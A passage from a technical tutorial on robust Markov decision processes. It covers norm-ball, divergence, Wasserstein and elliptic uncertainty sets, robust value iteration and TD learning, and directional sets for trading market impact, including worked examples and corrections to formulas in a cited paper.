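The norm-ball formula does not prevent negative probabilities. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that the definition of such a set includes implicit linear constraints that keep every entry of the row non-negative. Together with the condition that the entries sum to one, they confine the row to the probability simplex, the set of all valid distributions. Kumar and colleagues, like Ma and Huang, assume a radius small enough that the non-negativity constraints have no effect.

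In the example, the worst perturbation stays valid up to a radius of 0.5 for the $\ell_1$ ball, 0.35 for $\ell_2$ and 0.25 for $\ell_\infty$. At an $\ell_1$ radius of 0.6, the formula subtracts 0.3 from the probability of a rise, which is only 0.25. This leaves a probability of −0.05 and gives an expectation of 8.8. A valid adversary takes 0.25 from the rise and the other 0.05 from the unchanged price, which gives probabilities of (0.55, 0.45, 0) and an expectation of 8.9.

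The same procedure solves the constrained $\ell_1$ problem in general: move probability to the lowest-valued state, emptying the highest-valued states first, until half the radius is used up. Half the $\ell_1$ distance is called the total variation distance. For a total variation radius $\tau$, the minimum also has a dual form, a maximisation over a single number $\alpha$, which Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, take from Iyengar's 2005 paper:

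$$\min_P\sum_{s'}P(s')v(s')=\max_{\alpha}\Bigl\{\sum_{s'}P_0(s')\min\{v(s'),\alpha\}-\tau\bigl(\alpha-\min_{s'}v(s')\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from the lowest value to the highest. Each $\alpha$ gives a lower bound because capping the values at $\alpha$ cannot raise the expectation, and moving a probability of at most $\tau$ then lowers it by at most $\tau$ times the distance from $\alpha$ to the lowest value. Strong duality, a standard result for linear programs, guarantees that the best of these bounds is exact. For $\tau=0.1$ the best cap is 12, which leaves the values unchanged and gives $10-0.1\times4=9.6$. For $\tau=0.3$ the best cap is 10, which gives $9.5-0.3\times2=8.9$, as before. *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2024) uses a similar dual but multiplies the penalty by half the radius, so a radius of 0.2 there corresponds to 0.1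 here. Implementers need to know which convention a source follows.

A general solver can always handle other balls intersected with the simplex. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026), which deals with logical goals such as never leaving a safe region, shows how to write the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ balls as linear constraints. The $\ell_1$ ball needs one extra variable per next state for the absolute change in that state's probability.

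The small-radius assumption cannot hold when the nominal row contains a zero, because a norm ball that lets that entry rise also lets it fall below zero. Historical replay is the extreme case, since the recorded next state has probability 1 and every other state has probability 0. If the recorded price stays the same, the nominal row is (0, 1, 0), and the worst row within an $\ell_1$ radius of 0.2 is (0.1, 1, −0.1), with an expectation of 9.6. The worst valid row is (0.1, 0.9, 0), with an expectation of 9.8.

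Besides giving overly pessimistic estimates, the formula can make the value updates diverge. Consider two states that the process never leaves under the nominal kernel, with rewards of 0 and 1 per step. With $\gamma=0.9$, their values are 0 and 10. Suppose the first state has an $\ell_1$ radius of 0.3 and the second a radius of zero. No valid kernel can give the first state a value below 0, but the formula assigns a probability of 1.15 to staying there and −0.15 to reaching the second state. Once the second state's value is 10, each update replaces the first state's value $v$ with $1.035v-1.35$, which falls without limit. The contraction argument does not apply because it requires the weights to be probabilities.

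### Reweighting outcomes or adding new ones

Besides norm balls, builders often use sets based on statistical distances. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a row $P$ from the nominal row $P_0$ is $\sum P\log(P/P_0)$, and the chi-square divergence is $\sum (P-P_0)^2/P_0$. Both are infinite if $P$ gives positive probability to an outcome with zero probability under $P_0$, so the adversary can only reweight outcomes with positive nominal probability. Under KL, the worst row is proportional to $P_0e^{-v/\lambda}$, with $\lambda$ set by the radius. For a chi-square radius $\rho$, the worst expectation is the nominal mean minus $\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(v)}$, where $\mathrm{Var}(v)$ is the variance of the next-state value under the nominal row. This formula holds as long as no probability would turn negative. Beyond that point, the exact dual caps the values, as it does for total variation.

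The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. It requires a distance between states. In the example, let one unit be the step from a fall to an unchanged price, or from an unchanged price to a rise. Moving 0.1 of probability from a fall to a rise, which is two units, then gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.2.

We can see which sets allow new outcomes by adding a crash with nominal probability 0 and value 0, four units below the fall. The nominal expectation is still 10. The table uses a KL radius of 0.02 and a chi-square radius of 0.04, which keep every permitted row within 0.1 of the nominal row in total variation. Ho and colleagues match KL and $\ell_1$ radii the same way in their experiments.

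| Set | Size | Worst expectation, three prices | Worst expectation with the crash added |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.02 | 9.72 | 9.72 |
| Chi-square | 0.04 | 9.72 | 9.72 |
| Total variation (half of $\ell_1$) | 0.1 | 9.6 | 8.8 |
| $\ell_2$ ball | 0.2 | 9.43 | 8.18 |
| $\ell_\infty$ ball | 0.2 | 9.2 | 7.2 |
| Contamination | 10% | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| Wasserstein | 0.2 | 9.6 | 9.6 |

Adding a state that nobody has observed doesn't change the KL and chi-square results, but it greatly changes the results for the norm balls and the contamination set. The Wasserstein result stays the same because the crash's distance is in proportion to how bad it is. If the crash were only two units below the fall, the worst case would be 9.2.

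An uncertainty set can also explicitly exclude next states that have zero probability under the nominal model. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2021) defines its $\ell_1$ set this way, and Kumar and colleagues extend their penalties to what they call forbidden transitions. In their example, an agent moves one square at a time on a grid, so no disturbance should let it jump across the board. The same derivation works, but the spread covers only next states with positive nominal probability.

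Whether this restriction helps depends on the cause of the mismatch. If the nominal kernel comes from a physical model that correctly rules out some transitions, the restriction excludes impossible cases. Ma and Huang list as a limitation that their own sets can add new outcomes, and they suggest divergence-based sets as a possible remedy. In a replay, however, each row of the nominal kernel has only one possible outcome, so a KL set of any radius allows only the recorded next state and removes all uncertainty. Covering market impact from such data requires either a set that allows new outcomes or a nominal kernel that already spreads its probability over several prices.

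### Robust value iteration

Given a way to compute the worst expectation, robust value iteration finds a policy as follows:

1. Set $v(s)=0$ for every state.
2. For each state and action, compute the worst expectation of $v$ over the permitted rows, multiply it by $\gamma$ and add $r(s,a)$. Call the result $Q(s,a)$.
3. Replace each $v(s)$ by the largest $Q(s,a)$ in that state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values barely change, then choose the action with the largest $Q(s,a)$ in each state.

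If the nominal kernel is unknown, Chen, Chi and colleagues first estimate it from observed frequencies. To evaluate a fixed policy, step 3 averages $Q(s,a)$ over the policy's action probabilities instead of taking the maximum. If the action in the three-price example has a reward of 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the ordinary update gives it a value of $1+0.9\times10=10$, and the update with an $\ell_1$ radius of 0.2 gives $1+0.9\times9.6=9.64$.

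Robustness adds computation to each sweep through the states, but it doesn't increase the bound on the number of sweeps. In *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) bound the number of sweeps for ordinary value iteration by $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ln(\text{initial error}/\text{target error})$. This bound also holds for robust value iteration because the robust operator contracts at the same rate. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the initial error is at most 100, and reducing it to 0.01 takes at most about 920 sweeps.

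Finding the worst kernel itself, for instance to simulate it, requires more precision. Grand-Clément shows that if the estimated values of a policy are within $\epsilon$ of its robust values, the kernel that attains the minimum in the next update is within $2\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ of the worst case. For $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is 1.98.

The penalty formula has an awkward consequence for norm balls. Suppose every state-action pair has the same radius $\beta$, and the simplex constraints never matter. Then the penalty $\gamma\beta D_q(v)$ is the same number for every action in every state, so it can't change which action is best. Subtracting a constant from all the values doesn't change their spread either. If $v^*$ is the ordinary optimal value, the robust optimal value is therefore

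$$v^*(s)-\frac{\gamma\beta}{1-\gamma}D_q(v^*),$$

and the ordinary optimal policy is also robustly optimal. If 8 and 12 are the extreme values in the whole problem, an $\ell_1$ radius of 0.2 with $\gamma=0.9$ lowers every value by 3.6 and leaves the policy as it was.

A contamination set with the same share $c$ everywhere also adds one constant to every update. Apart from that constant, the problem is an ordinary one with discount factor $\gamma(1-c)$. With 10 per cent contamination and $\gamma = 0.9$, a builder could therefore get the same policy without any robust method by lowering $\gamma$ to 0.81.

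Norm balls start to influence decisions when their radii differ between actions. Suppose one action is worth 10 in the ordinary update and has a radius of 0.2, while another is worth 9.8 and has a radius of 0.05. The second radius may be smaller because the data contain many more examples of that action. With a spread of 2, the robust values are 9.64 and 9.71, so the agent switches to the second action. Forbidden transitions and simplex constraints can also change the policy, because they make the penalty depend on the nominal row.

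### Robust temporal-difference evaluation

Temporal-difference (TD) learning evaluates a policy from observed steps, without a table of nominal probabilities. For norm balls whose penalty formula is valid, the robust version differs from the ordinary one by a single term, which Ma and Huang describe as a solved shift:

1. In state $s$, draw an action $a$ from the policy and observe the reward $r$ and next state $s'$ in the training environment.
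2. Compute the spread $D_q(v)$ of the current value table.
3. Update the value of $s$ with a step size $\eta$:

$$v(s)\leftarrow v(s)+\eta\bigl[r+\gamma v(s')-\gamma\beta_{sa}D_q(v)-v(s)\bigr].$$

4. Continue from $s'$, gradually reducing $\eta$.

Suppose the current estimate is 10, the reward is 1, the price rises and $\eta=0.1$. Ordinary TD moves the estimate to 10.18. With an $\ell_1$ radius of 0.2, the penalty is 0.36, which lowers the new estimate to 10.144. Over many visits, the three next states occur in their nominal proportions, so the average target is $1+0.9\times10-0.36=9.64$, the same as in robust value iteration.

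The $\ell_1$ version requires tracking only the largest and smallest values. For other norms, or when the table is large, *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) suggests estimating the spread from batches of states.

The computation is this simple only because the penalty depends on $v$ alone. For KL, chi-square and simplex-constrained total variation sets, the worst expectation also depends on the nominal row, which can't be estimated adequately from one observed next state. If we assigned that state probability 1 in the nominal row, the KL penalty would be zero at every step, however large the radius.

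### Running costs

With $S$ states and $A$ actions, an ordinary sweep takes on the order of $S^2A$ operations, because each of the $SA$ state-action pairs needs an average over $S$ next states. A norm-ball penalty adds one calculation of the spread per sweep. In tests by Kumar and colleagues with 100 states and 20 actions, value iteration with sa-rectangular $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ penalties took 1.4 to 1.5 times as long as ordinary value iteration. Solving each $\ell_1$ minimum with a general linear-programming routine took about 16,700 times as long.

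Kumar and colleagues also treat s-rectangular balls, in which all actions in a state share one radius. This multiplies the penalty by the $q$-norm of the policy's action probabilities in that state. For an $\ell_1$ ball this norm is the largest action probability, so choosing between two actions with equal probability halves the penalty. If the actions are worth 10 and 9.9 and the full penalty is 0.36, the better action alone guarantees 9.64, while an equal mix guarantees $9.95-0.18=9.77$. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball the norm is always 1, so randomising does not reduce the penalty. These updates take little more computation than the sa-rectangular ones, but they too need a small radius.

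Ho and colleagues keep the simplex constraints in their February 2026 paper. Their algorithm guesses a value $\theta$ for a state and computes how much of the shared budget the adversary needs to push every action down to $\theta$ or below. For each action, it finds the valid row closest to the nominal one that makes the action worth at most $\theta$. If the distances add up to no more than the budget, the state's robust value is at most $\theta$; otherwise it is higher. The algorithm narrows down the robust value by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. For example, if two actions both have the three-price row and share an $\ell_1$ budget of 0.2, pushing each down to 9.8 uses 0.1, so the worst expectation is 9.8.

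Apart from logarithmic terms for accuracy, a sweep takes on the order of $AS^2\log S$ operations for a weighted $\ell_1$ norm, $AS^2\log A$ for KL, and $AS^3$ for a weighted $\ell_2$ norm. The best earlier method for the weighted $\ell_1$ norm needed $AS^3\log S$, and general-purpose interior-point solvers need about $A^3S^3$. The table gives the time for a complete run of value iteration on random problems with 100 states and $\gamma=0.99$, using one processor thread. The solver column gives the time for the fastest commercial program that Ho and colleagues tried.

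| Set | 10 actions, new method | 10 actions, solver | 100 actions, new method | 100 actions, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 23 s | 1,081 s | 104 s | 16,941 s |
| $\ell_2$ | 161 s | 834 s | 590 s | 10,014 s |
| KL | 160 s | 11,914 s | 547 s | failed |

The results against an older specialised method for $\ell_1$ sets are more mixed. That method, which follows the solution as the budget grows, took 4,241 seconds on the largest random problem, about 40 times as long as the new one. But it was faster on all 15 standard benchmarks, including a taxi-routing task that it solved in 31 seconds, compared with 560 for the new method. This is probably because each state-action pair can lead to 30 per cent of all states in the random problems, but to only a few in most of the benchmarks. The older method is still the better first choice for an $\ell_1$ set with few possible next states.

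## Building a set for shifts that have a direction

A norm ball around the nominal row lets the adversary move probability in either direction, but market impact goes only one way. Ma and Huang (NeurIPS 2025) object that a ball wide enough to contain the upward shift after a purchase must also contain an equal downward one. They move and stretch the set so that most of it lies on the plausible side.

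### The symmetry objection

Their example has five price levels, listed from the highest to the lowest, and the uncertainty set

$$\mathcal{U}=\Bigl\{u:\ \|u\|_\infty\le 2\varepsilon,\ \sum_i u_i=0\Bigr\}.$$

The perturbation $(\varepsilon,\varepsilon,-2\varepsilon,0,0)$ moves probability from the middle price to the two higher ones, as a purchase would. The perturbation $(0,0,-2\varepsilon,\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$ moves the same amount to the two lower prices. Both contain the same numbers in a different order, so they have the same norm, and any radius includes both or excludes both.

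Ma and Huang call a set symmetric if it is unchanged by every signed permutation, meaning any reordering of the entries combined with any changes of sign. They prove that no larger group of symmetries is common to all $\ell_p$ balls. An actual uncertainty set has fewer symmetries, because the entries must sum to zero and changing the sign of a single entry generally breaks that condition. Only reorderings and a reversal of all signs at once remain. The objection still holds, because it requires only swapping the rise with the fall.

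A set can also fail this definition without favoring either direction. A KL set's shape depends on the nominal probabilities, so reordering the entries usually changes the set. But if a rise and a fall have the same nominal probability, as in the three-price example, the KL adversary can shift probability toward either one equally easily.

### Who is hurt by the implausible direction

Including an implausible kernel can do harm only if it is the worst one for the policy. In the three-price example, the price falls, stays the same or rises with nominal probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the agent has just placed a buy order. Suppose the order actually moves 0.1 of probability from the fall to the rise, a perturbation of $(-0.1,0,0.1)$.

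The first case is an agent that already holds a lot of the asset, with next-state values of 8, 10 and 12. The $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.2 gives a worst expectation of 9.43, which the adversary reaches by making a fall more likely. But the order has made a fall less likely, and the holder's true expectation is 10.4. The objection is correct in this case, because the worst expectation is too low by 0.97, which is a large error.

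For a buyer who still has most of the order to fill, a rise makes the remaining shares more expensive, so the values are 12, 10 and 8. The ball's worst case is again 9.43, but the adversary now reaches it by making a rise more likely, which is the plausible direction. The buyer's true expectation is 9.6, so the ball is wrong only in being too large. A radius of 0.141, the length of the true perturbation, gives exactly 9.6. The ball still contains the implausible shift toward a fall, but that shift would help the buyer, so the adversary never picks it.

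The experiments in the paper seem closer to the buyer's case than to the holder's. Ma and Huang split the next state into the execution price and everything else, and let the adversary change only the distribution of the execution price, over three levels with the same nominal probabilities as above. This avoids the problem that a replay gives the recorded next state a probability of 1. The remaining features, including the cash left after the trade, then follow from the record and the execution price. An agent that buys at a higher price has less cash, so its value should fall as the price rises, and the worst case in a norm ball would already shift probability toward higher prices, which is the right direction. But a network may learn to assign higher values to higher prices, because they can signal the start of a trend or a gain on shares already held. Anyone applying the method should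 therefore check how the learned values vary with price before attributing a poor result to the ball's symmetry.

### Elliptic sets

An ellipse is the set of points whose distances to two fixed points, the foci, add up to no more than a given length. Ma and Huang use the same definition for perturbations, with any number of foci $u_1,\dots,u_N$ and any norm:

$$\mathcal{U}_{sa}=\Bigl\{u:\ \sum_{n=1}^{N}\|u-u_n\|\le\beta,\ \sum_i u_i=0\Bigr\}.$$

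A single focus at zero gives the ordinary norm ball. A single focus elsewhere gives a ball around a shifted kernel, which the builder could also get by editing the nominal kernel. Two foci give a set stretched along the line between them. As with norm balls, the formulas below assume the set is small enough to keep all probabilities non-negative.

The foci set the direction of the shift, so each action needs its own foci. In the three-price example, a natural choice for a buy order is one focus at zero, for no impact, and one at $(-0.1,0,0.1)$, for the expected impact. For a sell order, the foci are zero and $(0.1,0,-0.1)$. The definition also allows foci that depend on the state and the size of the order. In the reported experimental settings, however, they depend only on whether the order is a buy or a sell, so an order for 100 shares has the same foci as one for 100,000.

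For two foci and the $\ell_2$ norm, the worst case has a formula. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the foci, $c$ the distance between them and $e$ the unit vector from $u_1$ to $u_2$. Write a perturbation as $u=m+x$, let $\alpha$ be the component of $x$ along $e$, and let $\xi$ be the length of the rest. The distances from $u$ to the two foci are then

$$\sqrt{(\alpha+c/2)^2+\xi^2}\quad\text{and}\quad\sqrt{(\alpha-c/2)^2+\xi^2}.$$

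Requiring their sum to be at most $\beta$ and squaring twice to remove the roots gives

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{a^2}+\frac{\xi^2}{b^2}\le 1,\qquad a=\frac{\beta}{2},\qquad b=\frac12\sqrt{\beta^2-c^2}.$$

The set therefore reaches a distance $a$ from its midpoint along the line of the foci and a shorter distance $b$ across it. Since the entries of $u$ sum to zero, we can subtract the mean from the values without changing $u\cdot v$. Call the result $w$, and let $w_\perp$ be the part of $w$ at right angles to $e$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

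$$\min_{u\in\mathcal{U}_{sa}}u\cdot v=m\cdot v-\sqrt{a^2(e\cdot w)^2+b^2\|w_\perp\|^2}.$$

For the buy order with a bound of 0.2, $c$ is 0.141, $a$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 0.071. The midpoint is $(-0.05,0,0.05)$, which adds 0.2 to the holder's expectation. The holder's centred values $(-2,0,2)$ are parallel to the line through the foci and have length 2.83, so the square root is 0.283. The minimum is 0.2 − 0.283 = −0.083, and the worst expectation is 9.92.

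The elliptic set improves on the ball's 9.43 partly because it is smaller. It extends at most 0.171 from the nominal kernel, while the ball extends to 0.2. The table also includes a ball of radius 0.171.

| Set for a buy order | Holder's worst expectation | Buyer's worst expectation |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ ball, radius 0.2 | 9.43 | 9.43 |
| $\ell_2$ ball, radius 0.171 | 9.52 | 9.52 |
| Elliptic set, foci 0 and $(-0.1,0,0.1)$, bound 0.2 | 9.92 | 9.52 |
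| True impact only | 10.40 | 9.60 |

The smaller reach accounts for 0.09 of the holder's gain, and the direction accounts for the other 0.40. The buyer gains only from the smaller reach.

The elliptic set is displaced and stretched, but it is still symmetric about its midpoint $m$, because reflecting a perturbation through $m$ only swaps its distances to the two foci. A set that allows for an impact somewhat larger than expected must therefore extend equally far past the nominal kernel on the other side. The holder's worst perturbation is $(0.021,0,-0.021)$, a small fall after a purchase. The bound also controls the width of the set. A third agent with values of 8, 12 and 8, which any price movement hurts, has a worst expectation of 9.77, because the adversary can move some probability from the unchanged price to both extremes. The set protects against this volatility whether or not its builder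 intended it to. Three or more foci can produce a lopsided set, but then the $\ell_2$ formula no longer applies.

In robust temporal-difference learning, the correction $\gamma\,u^*\cdot v$, where $u^*$ is the worst perturbation for the action just taken, replaces the ball's penalty. Unlike a norm ball with one common radius, this correction can change which action looks best even when every action has the same bound. If buying and selling both led to the holder's values of 8, 10 and 12, both would be worth 9.43 under the ball, but buying would be worth 9.92 and selling 9.52 under the elliptic sets.

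### Errors in the printed formulas

Ma and Huang's formula for two $\ell_2$ foci matches the derivation above. Their other formulas still contain errors in the January 2026 revision, so an implementer should not copy them.

With one focus, the printed perturbation is

$$u^*=u_1+\beta\,\frac{\operatorname{sign}(w)\,|w|^{q-1}}{\|w\|_q^{q-1}},$$

where $w$ is now the value vector minus the centre used for the ball penalty, and the operations apply entry by entry. The plus sign makes this the maximiser. For the holder and an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.2, it gives $(-0.141,0,0.141)$ and an expectation of 10.57, the best case in the set. Replacing the plus with a minus gives the correct 9.43. In a learning algorithm, the printed version would turn the penalty for uncertainty into a bonus.

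The error for two $\ell_1$ foci is harder to see. The proof treats each coordinate separately and correctly derives a term containing $|v_j+\mu|$, where $\mu$ is the multiplier for the zero-sum condition. When it collects the coordinates in the next line, the absolute value is missing. The resulting formula is

$$u^*=m-\frac{\beta-\|u_1-u_2\|_1}{2}\,s,$$

where $s$ is $+1$ for the state with the highest value, $-1$ for the state with the lowest and zero elsewhere.

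Two states are enough to test it. Let the foci be $(0.05,-0.05)$ and $(-0.05,0.05)$, which are 0.2 apart, and let $v=(1,0)$. Every permitted perturbation has the form $(t,-t)$. Its distances to the foci sum to four times the larger of $|t|$ and 0.05, so $|t|$ can be at most a quarter of the bound.

| Bound $\beta$ | True minimum of $u\cdot v$ | Printed formula | Sum of distances at the printed solution |
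|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.075 | −0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | −0.15 | −0.20 | 0.8 |

At a bound of 0.3, the formula understates the risk, and at 0.6 it returns a perturbation outside the set. The formula is correct only when the bound is twice the distance between the foci.

A correct version follows from the geometry. In each coordinate, the two distances add up to the gap between the foci plus twice the distance by which $u_j$ lies outside that gap. The set is therefore the box between the foci, enlarged in every direction by an $\ell_1$ ball of radius $\rho=(\beta-\|u_1-u_2\|_1)/2$ and restricted to perturbations that sum to zero. Duality then gives

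$$\min_u u\cdot v=m\cdot v-\min_{\omega}\Bigl\{\tfrac12\sum_j|u_{1j}-u_{2j}|\,|v_j-\omega|+\rho\max_j|v_j-\omega|\Bigr\}.$$

The sum is the adversary's gain from moving within the box, and the last term is its gain from moving beyond the box. The printed formula leaves out the sum and counts the last term twice. The correct formula requires a search over a single number, $\omega$, which takes little compute because the expression in braces is convex.

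The general solution for any number of foci has a related error: it sets the multiplier on the distance constraint to $\|v+\mu\mathbf{1}\|_q$, which is correct for one focus. In the two-state example this gives 0.5, but the true multiplier is 0.25, and the procedure returns −0.05 regardless of the bound. The proof wrongly applies the dual limit for a single norm to a sum of several norms. For more than two foci, a general convex solver is safer.

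In the trading experiments, the elliptic policy did better than the ball policy on all three assets, but the printed settings for the elliptic set, which has two $\ell_1$ foci, make it empty. One focus for a buy order is $(-1/3,\,-1/3,\,0.1-1/3)$, in the order fall, unchanged, rise. Its entries sum to −0.9, while permitted perturbations sum to zero, so every permitted perturbation is at least 0.9 away from this focus in the $\ell_1$ norm. The bound is 0.0001, so no perturbation satisfies it, wherever the other focus is.

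The intended vector may have been $0.1\times(-1/3,-1/3,2/3)$, which does sum to zero. But if the other focus is at zero, the two are 0.133 apart and the set is still empty. A program that applied the printed $\ell_1$ formula anyway would get a negative value for $\beta-\|u_1-u_2\|_1$, which would reverse the adversary's move so that it helps the agent. If the foci nearly coincide, the method is effectively training on one kernel with a fixed, assumed impact. The code may well differ from the printed description, but the description doesn't establish which set produced the results.

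### Other ways to encode a direction

Robust optimisation used directional sets before reinforcement learning did. *Robust Portfolio Selection Problems* (2021), a review, notes that the classical box, ellipsoidal and budget sets all assume equal deviations on both sides of the nominal value. Xin Chen, Melvyn Sim and Peng Sun argued in 2007 that this is often unrealistic and proposed a set with separate measures of forward and backward deviation. *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (2014) extends the idea to cases where the mean must also be estimated from data, and gives a probabilistic guarantee for the result. *Robust Optimization for Electricity Generation* (2018) simply uses unequal bounds, letting electricity demand deviate five times as far in one direction as in the other.

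For transition probabilities, the most direct equivalent is a ball with added linear constraints. With three prices, the builder requires that a purchase not raise the probability of a fall or lower the probability of a rise. With more prices, a natural condition is that a purchase must not increase the probability of ending at or below any given price. In the five-level example, this keeps the upward perturbation and excludes the downward one. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) uses sets of this general kind, defined by linear and second-order cone constraints (an $\ell_2$ ball is an example of the latter), and reformulates the robust problem through duality. The simple penalty formula no longer applies, but standard solvers can solve the reformulated problem.

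Weighted norms can't express a direction. Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019), in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, argue against "uniform and symmetric" sets and derive the weights from a rough estimate of the value function. For an $\ell_1$ ball, each state's weight is proportional to the distance of its value from a chosen centre, so moving probability to or from extreme states uses up more of the radius. This can help a great deal against sampling error. On RiverSwim, a standard test in which an agent swims against a current, weighting a Bayesian $\ell_1$ set raised the guaranteed return at 95 per cent confidence from 2,278 to 21,591, although it made no difference to a set based on Bernstein's inequality. But the set stays centred on the nominal row, and any norm gives $u$ and $-u$ the same length. In the three-price example, the fall and the rise even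 get the same weight, and the holder and the buyer face equal penalties under every weighted norm.

Transport costs can be set differently for upward and downward moves. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) allows more general costs than the distance in a Wasserstein set. Staying put must cost nothing, but the cost of moving from one state to another may differ from the cost of moving back, and may be infinite. For a buy order, each upward price step could cost 1 and each downward step 5. With a budget of 0.2, the adversary can move a probability of 0.04 down one step, which lowers the holder's expectation to 9.92. Against the buyer, it can move 0.1 from the fall to the rise, which lowers the buyer's expectation to 9.6. The ratio of the costs reflects how confident the builder is about the direction.

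Another option is to specify complete kernels instead of perturbations. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) build the set for each state from mixtures of a finite list of generating kernels. These might come from a simulator run at several parameter values, such as low, normal and peak customer demand. If the generating kernels are the nominal one and one with the expected impact, the set for a buy order is the line segment between them, which contains no downward shifts. If all mixtures are allowed, the worst case is always one of the generating kernels, because an expectation over a mixture is a weighted average. The adversary in this example only has to compare two expectations, 10 and 10.4 for the holder, or 10 and 9.6 for the buyer.

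Li and colleagues use the same mixture weights for all actions in a state, which suits a market where one thin order book affects both purchases and sales. They also explain how to let the weights differ between actions. But mixtures don't reproduce every intermediate parameter value. If demand follows a Poisson distribution, the probability of exactly two customers is 18 per cent when the average is one, 22 per cent when it is three, and 27 per cent when it is two. Mixing the first two cases gives at most 22 per cent, which understates the risk to a policy that does badly with exactly two customers, so the list needs intermediate values too.

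Straight lines also combine well with balls. Suppose that the impact moves the kernel by some fraction, between 0 and 1, of a vector $d$, and that other errors add any perturbation in a norm ball of radius $\rho$. The adversary makes the two choices separately, so

$$\min_u u\cdot v=\min\{0,\,d\cdot v\}-\rho\,D_q(v),$$

where $D_q$ is the spread from the ball penalty. With $d=(-0.1,0,0.1)$ and an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.03, this gives 9.92 and 9.52, the same to two decimals as the elliptic set. Its two parameters are easier to set from evidence, since $d$ is a limit on the impact and $\rho$ a limit on everything else.

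| Set for a buy order | Holder | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.2 with linear direction constraints | 10.00 | 9.43 |
| Transport budget 0.2, downward steps five times as costly | 9.92 | 9.60 |
| Mixtures of the nominal and the impact kernel | 10.00 | 9.60 |
| The same mixtures plus an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.03 | 9.92 | 9.52 |

A model of how the environment responds to the agent's actions, where one exists, can supply both the direction of the shift and how it scales with the action. In *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, Abbade and Costa (2026) built three trading environments around the square-root law and the Almgren–Chriss framework, a standard model of the cost of executing large orders. Under the square-root law, an order four times as large moves the price twice as far. Such an environment describes one market, but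 running it with several impact coefficients would produce a list of generating kernels.

*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) gives a method for learning the range of such coefficients from observed transitions. The method takes a model whose probabilities are known expressions in unknown parameters, computes a confidence interval for each probability, and keeps the parameter values that satisfy all the intervals. Suppose a purchase of $q$ thousand shares moves a probability of $\kappa q$ from the fall to the rise. If live trades show that the probability of a rise is between 0.27 and 0.33 for 1,000 shares and between 0.31 and 0.39 for 2,000, then $\kappa$ lies between 0.03 and 0.07. The model then predicts a probability between 0.34 and 0.46 for 3,000 shares, even if nobody has placed such an order. A replay can't supply the intervals for 1,000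 and 2,000 shares. Sharing $\kappa$ across states makes the set non-rectangular, so Schnitzer and colleagues enlarge it to make the computation manageable.

The set's shape can come from the data even without a response model. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, fit boxes, convex hulls and ellipsoids to samples of estimated action values rather than transition probabilities. The ellipsoid's axes come from the covariance of the samples. Covariance gives the line along which the estimates vary but doesn't distinguish between the two directions along it, so the ellipsoid is symmetric about its centre, like a ball. The convex hull of the samples can be lopsided.

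The benefit of a directional set is easy to overrate, because removing kernels from a set can never make the worst case worse. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Chemotherapy Scheduling under Asymmetric and Multi-Modal Uncertainty* (2025), dropping the constraint on the skewness of treatment times raised the reported worst-case cost from 1,268 to 1,449, or 14 per cent. A larger set would have that effect whether or not the constraint led to a better schedule for patients. The solver also stopped with optimality gaps above a million per cent in both cases, so either figure may be far from the optimum. A fair test would compare the policies in environments that the builder did not use to define the set.

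### If the assumed direction is wrong

The holder's higher guarantee comes entirely from leaving out falls, so it fails if the price falls. Suppose the deployed kernel moves 0.1 of probability from the rise to the fall after a purchase, so the holder's expectation is 9.6. The ball of radius 0.2 contains this kernel, and its guarantee of 9.43 holds. The guarantees of 9.92 from the elliptic set and 10 from the ball with direction constraints both fail.

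The shortfall can accumulate. If the true expected next value is below the set's worst case by at most $\delta$ at every step, the policy's value can be below its robust value by up to $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and the elliptic set's shortfall of 0.32, this bound is about 2.9. Training also makes the error more likely to matter, because the agent will favour actions whose risks the set leaves out.

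The price can fall even when the purchase doesn't push it down, because bad news may arrive at the same time or the price may drop back once the order is complete. A directional set for the impact therefore needs a separate allowance for other causes, such as the ball of radius $\rho$ above. To cover the fall in this example, $\rho$ would have to be 0.141, which cuts the holder's guarantee to 9.6, so the builder has to choose between the higher guarantee and protection against the opposite shift.

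Keeping the nominal kernel in the set is also wise, because a small ball centred on the impact kernel alone would give the holder a worst case of nearly 10.4, above the nominal 10. The agent could then learn to buy in order to raise the price of the shares it already holds, and the objective, though meant to be cautious, would include that gain as certain.

An indexing mistake can also reverse the direction. Ma and Huang list the execution prices from low to high in their general description but from high to low in their three-price example. Copying the example's foci into a table that follows the general description would therefore swap the foci for buying and selling. With the foci used in this section, the swap would give the buyer a worst expectation of 9.92 instead of the correct 9.6, so training would barely account for the cost of impact.

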